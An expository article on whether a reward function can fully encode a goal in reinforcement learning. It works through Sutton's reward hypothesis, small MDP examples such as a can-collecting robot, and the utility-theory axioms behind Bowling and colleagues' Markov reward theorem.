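# The reward hypothesis: can a reward function fully encode optimal behaviour in reinforcement learning?

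## The reward hypothesis and the terms it uses

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns by trial and error. The program (the agent) acts, its surroundings (the environment) change in response, and after each action the agent receives a number, the reward. Training adjusts the agent's behaviour to make the total reward over time as large as possible. Engineers have used the method to make robots walk and programs play board games. In each case, they first had to turn an aim, such as walking or winning, into a rule for assigning rewards.

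The reward hypothesis is the claim that such a rule exists for every aim. The computer scientist Richard Sutton put it forward in 2004, writing that everything people call "goals and purposes" can be "well thought of" as maximising "the expected value of the cumulative sum of a received scalar signal", where the signal is the reward.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) traces the wording to Sutton's 2004 text, a 2017 lecture by the computer scientist Michael Littman, and the field's standard textbook. The textbook's third chapter, *Finite Markov Decision Processes* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), states the hypothesis in almost the same words. Littman had suggested the hypothesis to Sutton and Barto privately, and Bowling and colleagues put both Sutton's and Littman's names under it on their conference slides. The idea is now so entrenched that *Three Dogmas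 of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) counts it among the field's dogmas. It is older and narrower than the "reward-is-enough" hypothesis, which is a claim about where intelligence comes from.

### Sutton's sentence, phrase by phrase

"Goals and purposes" is the loosest phrase in the hypothesis, and testing the hypothesis requires an exact definition of it. In their lecture slides *Reinforcement Learning*, Abel and Herrmann (2025) suggest several. A goal might be a set of acceptable ways of behaving (for example, any that reach the target in under ten steps on average), a ranking of ways of behaving, or a ranking of individual runs. Bowling and colleagues start with something more basic, a preference relation over histories. A history is a complete record of what the agent observed and did, and the relation ranks both histories and gambles between them. Their definition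 doesn't refer to the environment, so a person can prefer a history that no available environment would produce.

Bowling and colleagues interpret "well thought of" much more strictly than "usefully described as", which it could also mean. For every preference relation, there must be a reward function and a rule for discounting later rewards under which one way of behaving ranks at least as high as another exactly when it does under the goal. The entire ranking must match, including the order of bad behaviours. A weaker reading requires only that the best behaviour under the reward also be the best under the goal. Much of the disagreement about the hypothesis arises because writers have different readings in mind.

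"Expected value" is the average of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A certain reward of 5 and a coin toss for 10 or nothing have the same expected value, so an agent that maximises expected value has no reason to prefer either. A designer who dislikes the coin toss has to choose rewards that give it a lower expected value.

The "cumulative sum" of rewards can be a plain total over a task that ends, a discounted total that gives later rewards less weight, or an average per step. The same goal can often be expressed in several of these ways. In an example from Sutton and Barto, a cart has to keep a pole balanced upright. The designer can treat each attempt as a separate task and give a reward of +1 for every step before the pole falls. Or the designer can let the task run indefinitely, give a reward of −1 at each fall and 0 otherwise, and discount later rewards. In both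 versions, the agent does best by keeping the pole up for as long as possible. Bowling and colleagues cover all these cases with one formula by letting the discount vary from step to step.

The last term is "received scalar signal". A scalar is a single number. In the textbook's example of a bioreactor, a vat of bacteria that makes useful chemicals, the agent reads many sensors and sets both a temperature and a stirring rate, but the reward is one number, the rate at which the vat produces the chemical. "Received" means that the number reaches the agent from outside. Sutton and Barto place the computation of reward in the environment even when it happens inside a robot's casing or an animal's body, because an agent that could alter its reward at will would no longer face a task. The reward also need not be a feeling. *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*, Taha's report on a 2023 discussion between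 Sutton and the philosopher Julia Haas, describes an athlete who puts up with pain in training for the sake of a later achievement, so the reward can be positive while the sensation is unpleasant.

### A robot with two states

The usual mathematical setting for reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability p(s′ | s, a) of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s, and a reward function r, which assigns a number to each step. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. A reward that meets this restriction is a Markov reward. Sutton and Barto advise treating the restriction as a requirement on the state description, which must include everything about the past that makes a difference to the future.

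A simplified version of their example, in which a robot collects empty drink cans in an office, illustrates every term. It has two states, high and low battery, and two actions, searching for cans and returning to the dock. The reward is the average number of cans collected, with a penalty of 3 if the battery goes flat and somebody has to rescue the robot. The numbers are chosen for easy arithmetic.

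| Battery | Action | Probability | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| high | search | 1 | low | 1.9 |
| high | dock | 1 | high | 0 |
| low | search | ½ | low | 1.9 |
| low | search | ½ | high, after a rescue | −3 |
| low | dock | 1 | high | 0 |

A policy is a rule that assigns each state either an action or a probability for each action. A policy that always assigns a single action is deterministic. With two states and two actions, there are four deterministic policies.

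The return is the sum of the rewards along one run, usually with later rewards discounted. Writing γ for the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1, the return is

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

With γ = 0.9, the first reward counts in full, the second is multiplied by 0.9 and the eleventh by about 0.35. The weights over all steps add up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, so an endless stream of bounded rewards has a finite return.

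Take the policy "search when high, dock when low". Starting from a high battery it brings in 1.9, 0, 1.9, 0 and so on. The return is 1.9 × (1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + …) = 1.9/0.19 = 10. Starting from a low battery, the same stream arrives one step later, and its return is 0.9 × 10 = 9. The same kind of sum gives the expected returns of the other three policies:

| Policy | From high | From low |
|---|---|---|
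| search when high, dock when low | 10 | 9 |
| always search | 3.79 | 2.10 |
| always dock | 0 | 0 |
| dock when high, search when low | 0 | −1 |

An optimal policy is one whose expected return no other policy exceeds, whatever the starting state. The first row beats the other three, but that leaves out policies that toss coins or keep track of the past. Dealing with those takes one more definition. The Q-value of an action in a state is the expected return from taking that action now and acting optimally afterwards. Suppose that 10 and 9 really are the best returns available from the two states. Then:

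- Q(high, search) = 1.9 + 0.9 × 9 = 10
- Q(high, dock) = 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9
- Q(low, search) = ½(1.9 + 0.9 × 9) + ½(−3 + 0.9 × 10) = 8
- Q(low, dock) = 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9

The largest Q-value is 10 in the high state and 9 in the low state, matching the state values used to compute them. These values therefore satisfy the Bellman optimality equation, in which the value of each state equals the Q-value of its best action. In a finite problem with γ below 1, this equation has exactly one solution, so 10 and 9 are the optimal values and no policy of any kind does better.

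The same reasoning applies to every finite discounted problem and shows that there is always an optimal policy that is deterministic and depends only on the current state, a result that later arguments use. One such policy picks, in each state, an action with the highest Q-value in the solution to the Bellman equation. Following it forever earns exactly the values in that solution. Choosing randomly between actions cannot do better, since an average of Q-values never exceeds the largest of them, though it does equally well among actions that tie for the highest. Remembering the past cannot help either, because under the Markov restriction the past does not affect what follows once the current state is known. This limits the hypothesis, since no Markov reward can make a policy that randomises or depends on history strictly better than every deterministic policy that depends only on the current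 state.

### Expression, encoding and learning

When people say that a reward function captures a goal, they may mean any of three claims. The expression claim is that every goal can be written as a reward function. The encoding claim is that the reward function settles which behaviour is optimal. The learning claim is that training on the reward produces that behaviour. Each can fail while the other two hold, and the sections below test them in that order.

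A reward function can fail to express what its designer wants even in a simple task. Sutton and Barto set an exercise about a robot in a maze that gets +1 for escaping and 0 at all other times, with no discounting. The robot shows no improvement. Escaping after ten steps and escaping after ten thousand both give a return of 1, so the reward doesn't express a designer's preference for a quick escape. A reward of −1 for every step spent in the maze would express that preference.

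The can-collecting robot's rewards have a less visible fault. Suppose its owner cares above all that the battery never goes flat, and about cans only after that. The rewards in the table give the right optimal policy, since a robot that docks whenever its battery is low never runs flat. But they rank some other policies in the wrong order. From a high battery, always searching is worth 3.79 and always docking is worth 0, even though a robot that always searches repeatedly needs rescuing and one that always docks never does. These rewards therefore express the owner's goal on the weak reading of "well thought of" but not on the strict one. Raising the penalty from 3 to 5 corrects this comparison, because the value of always searching falls to −2.41. It is much harder to determine whether, for every goal, some reward function can get all such comparisons right.

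In a finite problem, the optimal values follow from the definitions, but they depend on the discount factor and the environment as well as the reward function. In another of Sutton and Barto's exercises, an agent chooses between two loops. The left loop gives rewards of 1 and then 0, repeatedly, and the right loop gives 0 and then 2. The rewards stay the same, but the better choice depends on the discount factor γ. At γ = 0.9, the right loop is better, with a return of about 9.5 against 5.3. At γ = 0, only the next reward counts, so the left loop is better. At γ = 0.5, the returns are equal and both loops are optimal. Even when the reward function, discount factor and environment are all fixed, there may be several optimal policies where the designer had one in mind.

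A reward function can correctly encode a goal that the designer didn't intend, and the resulting behaviour is easily mistaken for a failure of encoding. Sutton and Barto warn against rewarding a chess program for taking pieces, because it may then find ways to take them even if it loses the game. Taking pieces is the best behaviour for that reward, but the designer wanted the program to win. Sutton and Barto's rule is that a reward should convey "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved".

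The definitions give the least support to the claim about learning. The agent usually has no table of probabilities, so it has to estimate Q-values from experience. If the can-collecting robot's first few searches on a low battery all succeed, it will estimate the value of searching in that state as close to 10, when the true value is 8. If training stops at that point, the learned policy is to always search, which earns 3.79 from a high battery, while the optimal policy earns 10. The ranking of the suboptimal policies then matters a great deal, because the designer gets one of them.

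Sutton and Barto say that agents rarely learn an optimal policy in practice. Backgammon has about 10²⁰ states, and they estimate that an exact solution would have taken the fastest computers of the day thousands of years. Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program, TD-Gammon, still learned to play with exceptional skill. But it may choose badly in a large fraction of all possible positions, namely those that never come up in games against experts. Mistakes there lose it almost no reward, so training does little to remove them.

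## Why a reward function is taken to encode the desired behaviour

Reinforcement learning researchers mostly take for granted that a reward function can encode the behaviour they want. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) calls this "a backdrop assumption" of the field. A proof supports the assumption, but it covers much less than it seems to.

### A reward for any chosen policy

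Suppose a designer has already chosen a deterministic policy that depends only on the current state. In *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) turn it into a reward function by giving the agent +1 whenever it takes the action the policy prescribes and −1 whenever it takes any other. No step gives more than 1, so no return can exceed 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). The chosen policy receives exactly that return from every state, so it is optimal. A policy that ever departs from it receives −1 instead of 1 at that step, so its return is lower. The argument does not depend on the transition probabilities.

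In tasks that end, the +1 can make the chosen policy suboptimal. Suppose a robot is in a corridor of four squares. The correct action moves it forward one square and, from the fourth square, out of the door, which ends the task. A wrong turn on the fourth square sends it back to the first. With γ = 0.9, walking straight out earns a return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 = 3.44. A robot that takes the wrong turn every time gets three rewards of +1 and one of −1 per lap, forever, for a return of 5.76.

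Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, use a version without this fault. The right action earns 0 and any other earns −1, so no policy can total more than 0, whether or not the task ends. A state can also have several acceptable actions, each earning 0. The optimal policies are then those that take only acceptable actions, including those that choose among them at random. Skalse and Abate show that every set of optimal policies has this form. No reward can therefore make playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only optimal policy, because always playing rock would be optimal too.

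The encoding claim is therefore true for a deterministic policy that depends only on the state. Skalse and Abate nonetheless call the problem "rather trivial" on this definition of a task. The designer has to know the right action in every state before writing the reward. For backgammon, that means a list of the best moves in about 10²⁰ positions, and anybody who had the list could program it in directly. Designers turn to rewards because they have no such list, so a reward that requires one doesn't help them. Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, a dissertation on reward design, gives two common reasons why they lack it: the best behaviour may be too complicated to compute, or the designer may not know the environment well enough.

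The +1/−1 reward also ranks the other policies badly. Suppose the can-collecting robot, with γ = 0.9, gets +1 for each action that matches the policy "search when high, dock when low" and −1 for each that doesn't. Starting from a high battery, that policy earns 10, always searching earns −2.41 and always docking earns −10. But the robot's owner, who cares above all that the battery never goes flat, would rank always docking above always searching. The reward measures only how often a policy's actions match the chosen policy, not how much harm the mismatches do.

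Abel and colleagues make the same complaint about a textbook grid world with a goal square and a fire. Specifying only the best route to the goal doesn't establish whether walking into the fire is worse than standing still at the start. Because training seldom finds the best policy, Skalse and Abate treat a task as a ranking of all policies. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh also go beyond specifying a single policy and define goals by preferences, which can compare any two ways of behaving.

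### When the environment changes

A more useful argument for rewards is that they can still apply after the environment changes, when a list of actions cannot. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) study how to infer the reward an agent is maximising from its behaviour. The Gradient's introduction to the method, *Learning from humans*, quotes their reason for doing this, which is that the reward function is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task".

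A small maze with two rows of three squares shows what "transferable" means here. A robot starts at the bottom left, and the exit is the top-left square. A wall separates the rows except for a gap at the right-hand end. The reward is −1 for every step until the robot gets out, with no discounting. The best route is right, right, up, left, left, for a return of −5.

Now somebody moves the wall so that the gap is in the middle. A robot that has copied the old route walks past the gap, reaches the right-hand end and pushes upwards against the wall forever. A robot that works out a new policy from the old reward goes right, up and left, and gets out in three steps. The designer didn't have to change the reward, because it never specified the route.

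Not every reward carries over to a new maze in this way. Suppose the designer had instead given 0 for each action on the old route and −1 for anything else. This reward makes the same route optimal in the original maze. In the new one, though, the robot loses nothing by pushing against the wall forever and loses 1 by going through the gap, so it stays inside. The step penalty carries over because it depends on a result (time spent in the maze), while the other reward depends on the particular actions taken. An observer who watched the robot only in the original maze couldn't tell which of the two rewards it was maximising. Ng and Russell call this degeneracy. They propose picking a reward that separates the observed policy as far as possible from other policies, but that reward isn't guaranteed to be the one that transfers.

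Even a reward for results can lead to the wrong behaviour in a new place. Suppose the owner of the can-collecting robot moves it to a smaller office, where searching on a low battery runs it flat one time in ten instead of one time in two. The rewards are still 1.9 for a search and a penalty of 3 for a rescue. The optimal policy in the old office was to dock when low. In the new office, that policy is still worth 10 from a high battery, but always searching is worth 14.95. The optimal robot therefore repeatedly searches until it runs flat, which is what its owner most wanted to avoid. The penalty of 3 produced the right behaviour in the old office only because searching on a low battery was more likely to run the robot flat there.

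A reward function also leaves out whatever its designer forgets to include. Sorg imagines a self-driving car that is rewarded for reaching its destination and punished for crashing. It drives on the shoulder of the road because nothing in the reward counts against doing so. A car that copied human drivers would probably have kept to its lane as they do, even if nobody had listed that as a requirement. So portability is a reason to prefer rewards when the designer can state the whole aim and the surroundings are likely to change. When much of the aim is unstated, copying has an advantage that the maze example doesn't show.

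### Defining a task and helping an agent learn it

Sorg points out that a single reward function is usually used both to measure how well the agent has done and to steer it while it learns. In chess, a reward for winning measures performance very well but guides learning poorly, because the program gets no feedback until the game is over. A designer may therefore add a reward for capturing the opponent's queen, even though the aim is to win. Sutton and Barto warn that the program may then capture pieces but lose the game.

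Sutton prefers to leave the reward unchanged and guide the program with a learned value function, which predicts the final outcome from the current position. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), he explains how this works in temporal-difference learning, a method he helped to invent. When a capture improves the prospects of winning, the prediction rises, and the rise immediately reinforces the move. Once the predictions are accurate, a capture that leads into a trap brings no such rise. Sutton admires the chess of DeepMind's program AlphaZero, which also learned to predict the final outcome and was rewarded only for results. It gives up pieces for a better position and can stay behind in material for a long time, which a bonus for captures would have discouraged.

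In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) found that an agent with limited planning or perception can score better on the designer's reward if it trains on a different reward.

Abel and colleagues use a thought experiment to separate choosing a task from expressing it as a reward function. Alice chooses a task, then has to find a reward function that conveys it to Bob, an agent that maximises reward. She may know far more about the environment than Bob can perceive, and she may think of the task in words, as a state of affairs she wants to bring about. Under the reward hypothesis, she can always find a suitable reward function. Abel and colleagues leave the question of how fast Bob learns for later work.

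A change to the reward can help an agent learn without better expressing the goal, and this affects what counts as evidence for the hypothesis. A designer who has to add a bonus for queens in chess hasn't found a counterexample, since the reward for winning already expressed the goal. A robot that learns to walk after many adjustments to its reward is only weak evidence for the hypothesis, because the adjustments may have helped it learn without making the reward a better statement of what the designer wanted.

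### Is reward enough for intelligence?

Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton make a bolder claim in *Reward Is Enough* (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2021). They propose that intelligence and its abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. AI researchers had tended to give each ability its own goal, such as recognising objects for perception or parsing sentences for language. Silver and his co-authors suggest that maximising a single reward could require all of these abilities.

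The main example in "Reward is enough" is a squirrel whose reward is satiation, the opposite of hunger. To keep hunger down, it has to tell good nuts from bad ones, move well enough to collect them, plan where to hide them and remember where they are. It also needs some social intelligence to bluff about its stores so that others don't steal them. A kitchen robot rewarded for cleanliness would need a similar range of abilities, including enough language to predict a mess from a conversation. The paper adds that maximising reward explains why an ability exists as well as what it does. For example, an animal that can tell crocodiles from logs is less likely to be eaten.

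Programs that play Go are a working example. According to McGill University's lecture slides on the article, earlier programmers treated the game as several problems, using pattern recognition for the shapes that stones form, local search for tactics, and combinatorial game theory, a branch of mathematics, for endgames. DeepMind's AlphaGo had one goal, to win as many games as possible, and according to the slides it came to handle all three problems better and as parts of one skill. AlphaGo started from records of human games, so its successor AlphaZero, which learned without them, is cleaner evidence.

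None of this shows that every goal has a reward function. The claim about goals is that any goal can be expressed as a reward. The claim about intelligence is that an agent would need a wide range of abilities to maximise a reward, perhaps a very simple one, in a rich environment. Either could be true without the other. A squirrel may need memory and planning to keep hunger down even if some human goals have no reward function. And every goal might have a reward function even if an agent in a bare grid of squares needs only a few simple skills. The McGill slides concede that most environments in reinforcement learning research are not rich enough for the claim about intelligence. *Scalar Reward Is Not Enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2022) disputes the claim about intelligence, arguing that a single number is too little.

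The examples also skip the hard part of Alice's job, which is designing the reward. The rules of Go determine the winner, so the reward needs no design. No such rule exists for a clean kitchen. A footnote in the article suggests that a person might inspect it from time to time, but the inspector would then have to turn the goal into a number. The slides do address whether anybody can come up with the right reward functions, stating that it is "surprisingly easy" under certain circumstances and citing Abel and colleagues. That paper gives an efficient procedure for finding a Markov reward where one exists, but it also proves that none exists for some tasks.

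### Sutton's position now

Sutton's recent work still rests on the hypothesis. His main project is OaK ("options and knowledge"), a design for an agent that learns throughout its life. Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025), a summary of a talk by Sutton on the design, describes a cycle of five steps. The agent constructs a new feature of its experience, sets itself a subtask based on that feature, learns an option (a way of behaving that solves the subtask), learns a model of what the option leads to, and uses the model to plan.

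In May 2026 Sutton presented OaK in a lecture at MIT. The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026) reports that he played a video of a baby moving from toy to toy and voiced its questions, such as whether it could make a sound happen again. The baby comes up with these problems itself. An OaK agent would likewise invent its own subtasks in pursuit of reward, so the designer would have to define only the overall task. Sutton told the audience that he had no large-scale examples, mainly because neural networks cannot yet learn continually without forgetting or losing the ability to learn. OaK is a plan that assumes the reward hypothesis and cannot yet serve as evidence for it.

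Sutton has also founded a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed to build agents that learn from their own experience. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a podcast about the company, Sutton calls having a goal "a central part of the mind". In 2025, he and David Silver, lead author of *Reward Is Enough*, wrote an essay about a coming "era of experience", in which agents would learn mostly from the results of their actions and much less from human data.

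When Patel asked what the reward of a general agent would be, Sutton answered that it is "arbitrary". His examples were winning for a chess player, perhaps something to do with nuts for a squirrel, and pleasure and the avoidance of pain for animals in general. He added that the reward should also include a component for a growing understanding of the environment. It is unclear whether this component helps to define the task, which would make understanding one of the agent's goals, or is there to help the agent learn. In the second case it resembles the bonus for capturing a queen, and a designer would have to check that it doesn't distract the agent from the task.

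Sutton's firmest statement in the interview is that in reinforcement learning "the right thing to do is the thing that gets you reward". This is true for Bob, who has nothing else to go by. If it were also true for Alice, the reward hypothesis could not fail, because she would have no separate goal that the reward could misrepresent. But Alice does have a separate goal, as the example of the can-collecting robot shows. Before choosing any reward values, the robot's owner already wanted its battery never to go flat, and could see that the values were wrong when the robot changed offices. A fair test of the hypothesis therefore has to describe goals without mentioning reward.

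## What preferences must satisfy to be written as a reward

Bowling and colleagues describe a goal as a person's ranking of histories and of gambles between them, without mentioning reward. In a given environment, a policy produces a gamble over histories of each length, so a ranking of gambles can also be used to rank policies.

Policies can run forever, but the ranking covers only finite histories. Bowling and colleagues therefore count one policy as at least as good as another if, from some length onwards, the person likes its gamble at least as much. A policy that starts slowly can still rank higher under this rule, but some pairs stay unranked. Suppose that rewards add up, and that one policy earns 1, −1, 1, −1 and so on while another earns 0, 1, −1, 1 and so on. The lead changes at every step, so neither policy counts as at least as good as the other. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax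 and semantics of goals*, call the rule a natural choice but only one of several.

### Four axioms about gambles

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern set out the first four conditions on the ranking in the 1940s, in their work on game theory.

Completeness requires that, for every pair of gambles, a person either prefers one or is indifferent between them, so a person may like an apple and a banana equally. The requirement is a problem for anyone who thinks that justice and mercy cannot be compared, because having no view is not the same as being indifferent.

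Transitivity rules out circular preferences. If somebody prefers an apple to a banana, a banana to chocolate and chocolate to an apple, no set of numbers can match these preferences, because the apple's number would have to be larger than itself.

Independence requires your preference between two alternatives to stay the same when each is mixed with the same third alternative in a gamble. Suppose you prefer an apple to a banana. One coin gives an apple on heads and chocolate on tails, and an identical coin gives a banana on heads and chocolate on tails. You must then prefer the first coin, whatever the probability of heads. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh defend the axiom by imagining that the coin has already landed but nobody has looked. If it shows tails, you get chocolate whichever coin you chose. If it shows heads, you get an apple or a banana, and you prefer the apple. The argument is persuasive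 in this example, but goals that limit risk often break the axiom.

Continuity requires that if somebody likes A best, B next and C least, there is a probability p at which a gamble that gives A with probability p, and C otherwise, is exactly as good as B. The owner of the can-collecting robot, who puts the battery before any number of cans, violates this requirement. Let A be a day with many cans, B a day with none, and C a day on which the battery goes flat. The owner prefers A to B, but prefers B to any gamble with even a tiny chance of C. No reward function can match these preferences. If a can gives a reward of 1 and a flat battery gives −1,000, an optimal robot will accept a 1-in-2,000 risk of running flat to collect one more can. A larger penalty makes the acceptable risk smaller but never zero, so although raising the penalty from 3 to 5 corrected one comparison for this owner, no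 penalty would correct them all.

When a ranking meets all four axioms, the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem guarantees a utility function, u, that gives each history a number. The better of two gambles is always the one with the higher expected utility. The utilities can be worked out from break-even points, with the best history (here, a good day) set to 1 and the worst (a flat battery) set to 0. If a less strict owner would be equally happy with a day without cans and a gamble with a 90% chance of a good day and a 10% chance of a flat battery, the day without cans has a utility of 0.9. The choice of 1 and 0 is arbitrary, because multiplying all the utilities by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, doesn't change the ranking.

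A goal that breaks the axioms can still have a best policy. *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies* (2023) gives examples of decision problems that have optimal policies even though the preferences cannot be expressed as an expected reward. Similarly, docking whenever the battery is low is still the best policy for the strict owner in the original office.

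The four axioms already make the reward hypothesis true if the reward may depend on the entire past. Set the utility of the empty history, in which nothing has happened yet, to 0. Then let the reward for a step t, taken after a history h, be the rise in utility that the step brings:

r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h)

Here h·t means h followed by t. Along a run, these rewards add up to the utility of the whole history, because the intermediate utilities cancel.

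A traveller might value a trip by its best moment, and an uncertain trip by the expected value of its best moment. If three moments are worth 5, 3 and 10 on their own, the utility of the trip rises from 0 to 5, stays at 5 and then rises to 10. The rewards are these increases, 5, 0 and 5, which total 10. The second moment earns nothing because a better one came first, but it would have earned 3 at the start of a trip. Bowling and colleagues point out that computing such a reward generally requires a complete memory of the history, which a limited agent or observer may not have. Preferences must satisfy a further axiom to be written as a Markov reward.

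### The fifth axiom

The fifth axiom limits how a step of experience may change the value of what follows it. To state it in terms of preferences alone, Bowling and colleagues first show that a ranking of gambles can express how strong a preference is. If A is better than B by exactly as much as C is better than D, then u(A) − u(B) = u(C) − u(D), where u is utility, and so u(A) + u(D) = u(B) + u(C). Halving both sides turns each into the expected utility of a fair coin toss. Someone with these preferences is therefore indifferent between a toss for A or D and a toss for B or C. Rankings of gambles with weighted coins can show that one difference is two or three times as large as another.

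Now write t·A for the gamble A with the step t put in front of it. The axiom, temporal γ-indifference, requires each step t to have a number γ(t) between 0 and 1 such that, for all gambles A and B, the person is indifferent between these two mixtures:

- t·A with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and otherwise B
- t·B with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and otherwise A

In utilities, this becomes

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)]

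Putting t in front multiplies every difference between continuations by γ(t). With γ(t) = ½, differences of 8 and 2 become 4 and 1. With γ(t) = 1, differences stay the same. Suppose a coin toss decides whether somebody goes to a party or to the dentist, and a train ride has to come before one of the two. If the ride has γ(t) = 1, the person must not mind whether it comes before the party or the dentist.

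The Markov reward theorem, the main result of the paper, is that a ranking satisfies all five axioms exactly when some utility function ranks gambles by their expected utility, gives the empty history 0 and obeys

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

The reward r(t) depends only on the step t. Given the utility function, the proof is short. Let B be the empty history, so that u(B) = 0 and t·B = t. The condition above becomes u(t·A) − u(t) = γ(t)u(A), and defining r(t) = u(t) gives the formula. Conversely, the formula implies that u(t·A) − γ(t)u(A) equals r(t) for every A, which is the fifth axiom rearranged. A revised version of the paper links to a formalisation of the theorem in Lean 4, a language for computer-checked proofs. Disputes about the hypothesis therefore concern the axioms and the definitions of a goal and of reward.

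Bowling and colleagues also provide an algorithm that builds the reward from a person's preferences. It needs comparisons only among single steps, steps taken twice in a row and the empty history. It sorts these from worst to best, finds break-even points to give each a utility, and sets

r(t) = u(t) and γ(t) = u(t·t)/u(t) − 1

If a step is worth 4 when it happens once and 6 when it happens twice, its reward is 4 and its discount is ½, because the second occurrence adds half as much value as the first. The amount of calculation depends on the number of possible steps, not on the length of the histories. This method can't find the discount of a step worth exactly 0, because it would divide zero by zero. The designer would have to put that step in front of some other history to find its discount.

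### Discounts, endings and averages

Applying the formula repeatedly gives the utility of a longer history:

u = r(t₁) + γ(t₁)r(t₂) + γ(t₁)γ(t₂)r(t₃) + …

If γ(t) is the same number below 1 at every step, this is the usual discounted return. In an episodic problem, where the agent makes separate attempts at a task, γ(t) = 0 at the step that ends each attempt, so nothing after that step counts. The person's preferences determine γ(t) at each step, so the designer doesn't choose between these forms.

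With γ(t) = 1 throughout, rewards simply add up, and the total may grow without limit. The rule for comparing policies still works in many such cases. Suppose one policy earns 2 at every step, while another earns 100 at the first step and 1 at each later step. Their totals are equal after 99 steps, and the first policy is ahead from then on. Bowling and colleagues prove that a policy with a higher average reward always pulls ahead eventually and stays ahead.

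The rule can also rank policies that have the same long-run average reward. A policy that earns 100 on the first step and 1 on every later step has the same long-run average as one that earns 1 on every step, but its total is always 99 higher, so the rule ranks it higher. Someone who cared only about the long-run average would be indifferent between the two.

### A trip valued by its best moment

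The traveller's ranking meets the first four axioms because it comes from an expected utility, but it breaks the fifth. Consider a first moment, t, worth 5, followed by one of two continuations whose best moments are worth 3 and 0. On their own, the continuations differ by 3. After t, both trips have a best moment worth 5, so they differ by 0 and γ(t) must be 0. If the continuations' best moments are instead worth 10 and 0, the trips after t are worth 10 and 5. The difference falls from 10 to 5, so γ(t) must be ½. No single γ(t) fits both cases. The axiom also excludes the XOR task, in which the agent should take different actions in two states, but it doesn't matter which action it takes in which state.

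The algorithm would still produce a reward for this traveller. A moment worth 5 to them is still worth 5 when it happens twice, so the formula gives γ(t) = 5/5 − 1 = 0, as it does for every other moment with a positive value. Under the resulting reward, a trip is worth only as much as its first moment. Bowling and colleagues offer the algorithm only for preferences known to satisfy the axioms, and it would give no warning to a designer who hadn't checked that they do.

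Earlier moments can also reverse the traveller's decisions. At the start of a trip, a guaranteed moment worth 4 beats a coin toss for 7 or 0, which is worth 3.5 on average. After a moment worth 5, the coin toss is better, because the guaranteed 4 leaves the value of the trip at 5, while the toss raises it to 7 or leaves it at 5, an average of 6. *To the Max* (2024) likewise points out that when an agent maximises the largest reward in a run, its best action depends on the largest reward so far as well as on the current state.

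Some practical goals have this form. In drug discovery, a program searches a series of molecules for one with a very high score, and their total score is irrelevant. Gottipati, Pathak and colleagues (2020), in *Maximum Reward Formulation In Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to maximise the expected best score instead of the expected sum, and achieved the best results at the time on a molecule-generation task modelled on real drug discovery.

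*To the Max* solves the problem by adding the largest reward so far to the state. The new reward at each step can then be the amount, if any, by which the original reward exceeds that maximum, which is a Markov reward in the enlarged state. *Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extends the idea to other goals that aren't sums. It adds a summary of past rewards to the state and converts the goal into an ordinary sum that gives every policy the same return as before. A poorly chosen summary can grow with the length of the run, but a small, fixed-size one was enough for each goal the paper examined.

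*History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (Haskell, 2026) derives the minimum memory a goal requires in tasks of fixed length. Two histories can share a memory state if they end in the same physical state, the person is indifferent between them whatever common plan follows, and both conditions still hold after any further step. For the traveller, this merges exactly those histories that have the same current situation and the same record.

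Enlarging the state preserves the hypothesis but weakens it. In the extreme case, every history counts as a separate state, and any ranking that meets the first four axioms has a Markov reward. The fifth axiom is therefore informative only once someone has defined the state. It then tests whether the state includes enough of the past for the goal.

### Fixed and variable discounts

Some reasonable goals also need a discount that varies from step to step. *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019) describes an agent that walks forever along a cliff with three parallel paths. Staying on the low path is worth 100, the middle path 0 and the high path 50. The agent can jump down one level at a time but cannot climb back up.

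Suppose that heading for the low path at once is worth 80 from the middle path and 70 from the high path, and that staying on the current path for one step first lowers each value by 10. Staying on the middle path forever is worth 0, so each step there must have a reward of 0. Waiting there for one step is then worth 70 only if 80γ = 70, so the discount factor γ must be ⅞. Staying on the high path forever is worth 50, so each step there must have a reward of 50(1 − γ). Waiting there for one step is worth 60 only if 50(1 − γ) + 70γ = 60, which requires γ = ½, so no fixed discount factor gives the right values on both paths.

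Pitis proves that for any fixed discount γ below 1, some reward function still makes the person's preferred policy optimal and gives it the correct values. However, that function may reverse the ranking of worse policies. In the cliff example with γ = 0.9, it assigns −30 to the high path and −20 to the middle path, although the high path is better. The reward hypothesis with a fixed discount therefore holds in the cliff example on the weak reading of "well thought of" but fails on the strict one.

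Pitis derived a formula much like that of Bowling and colleagues from seven axioms: slightly different versions of the four about gambles, and three about planning over time. Unlike them, Pitis ranked pairs of a starting state and a policy, because it is unclear how to judge a finished run in which the agent took a serious risk but came to no harm. Bowling and colleagues can represent such a risk only by ranking gambles over histories, including those in which the risk ended badly.

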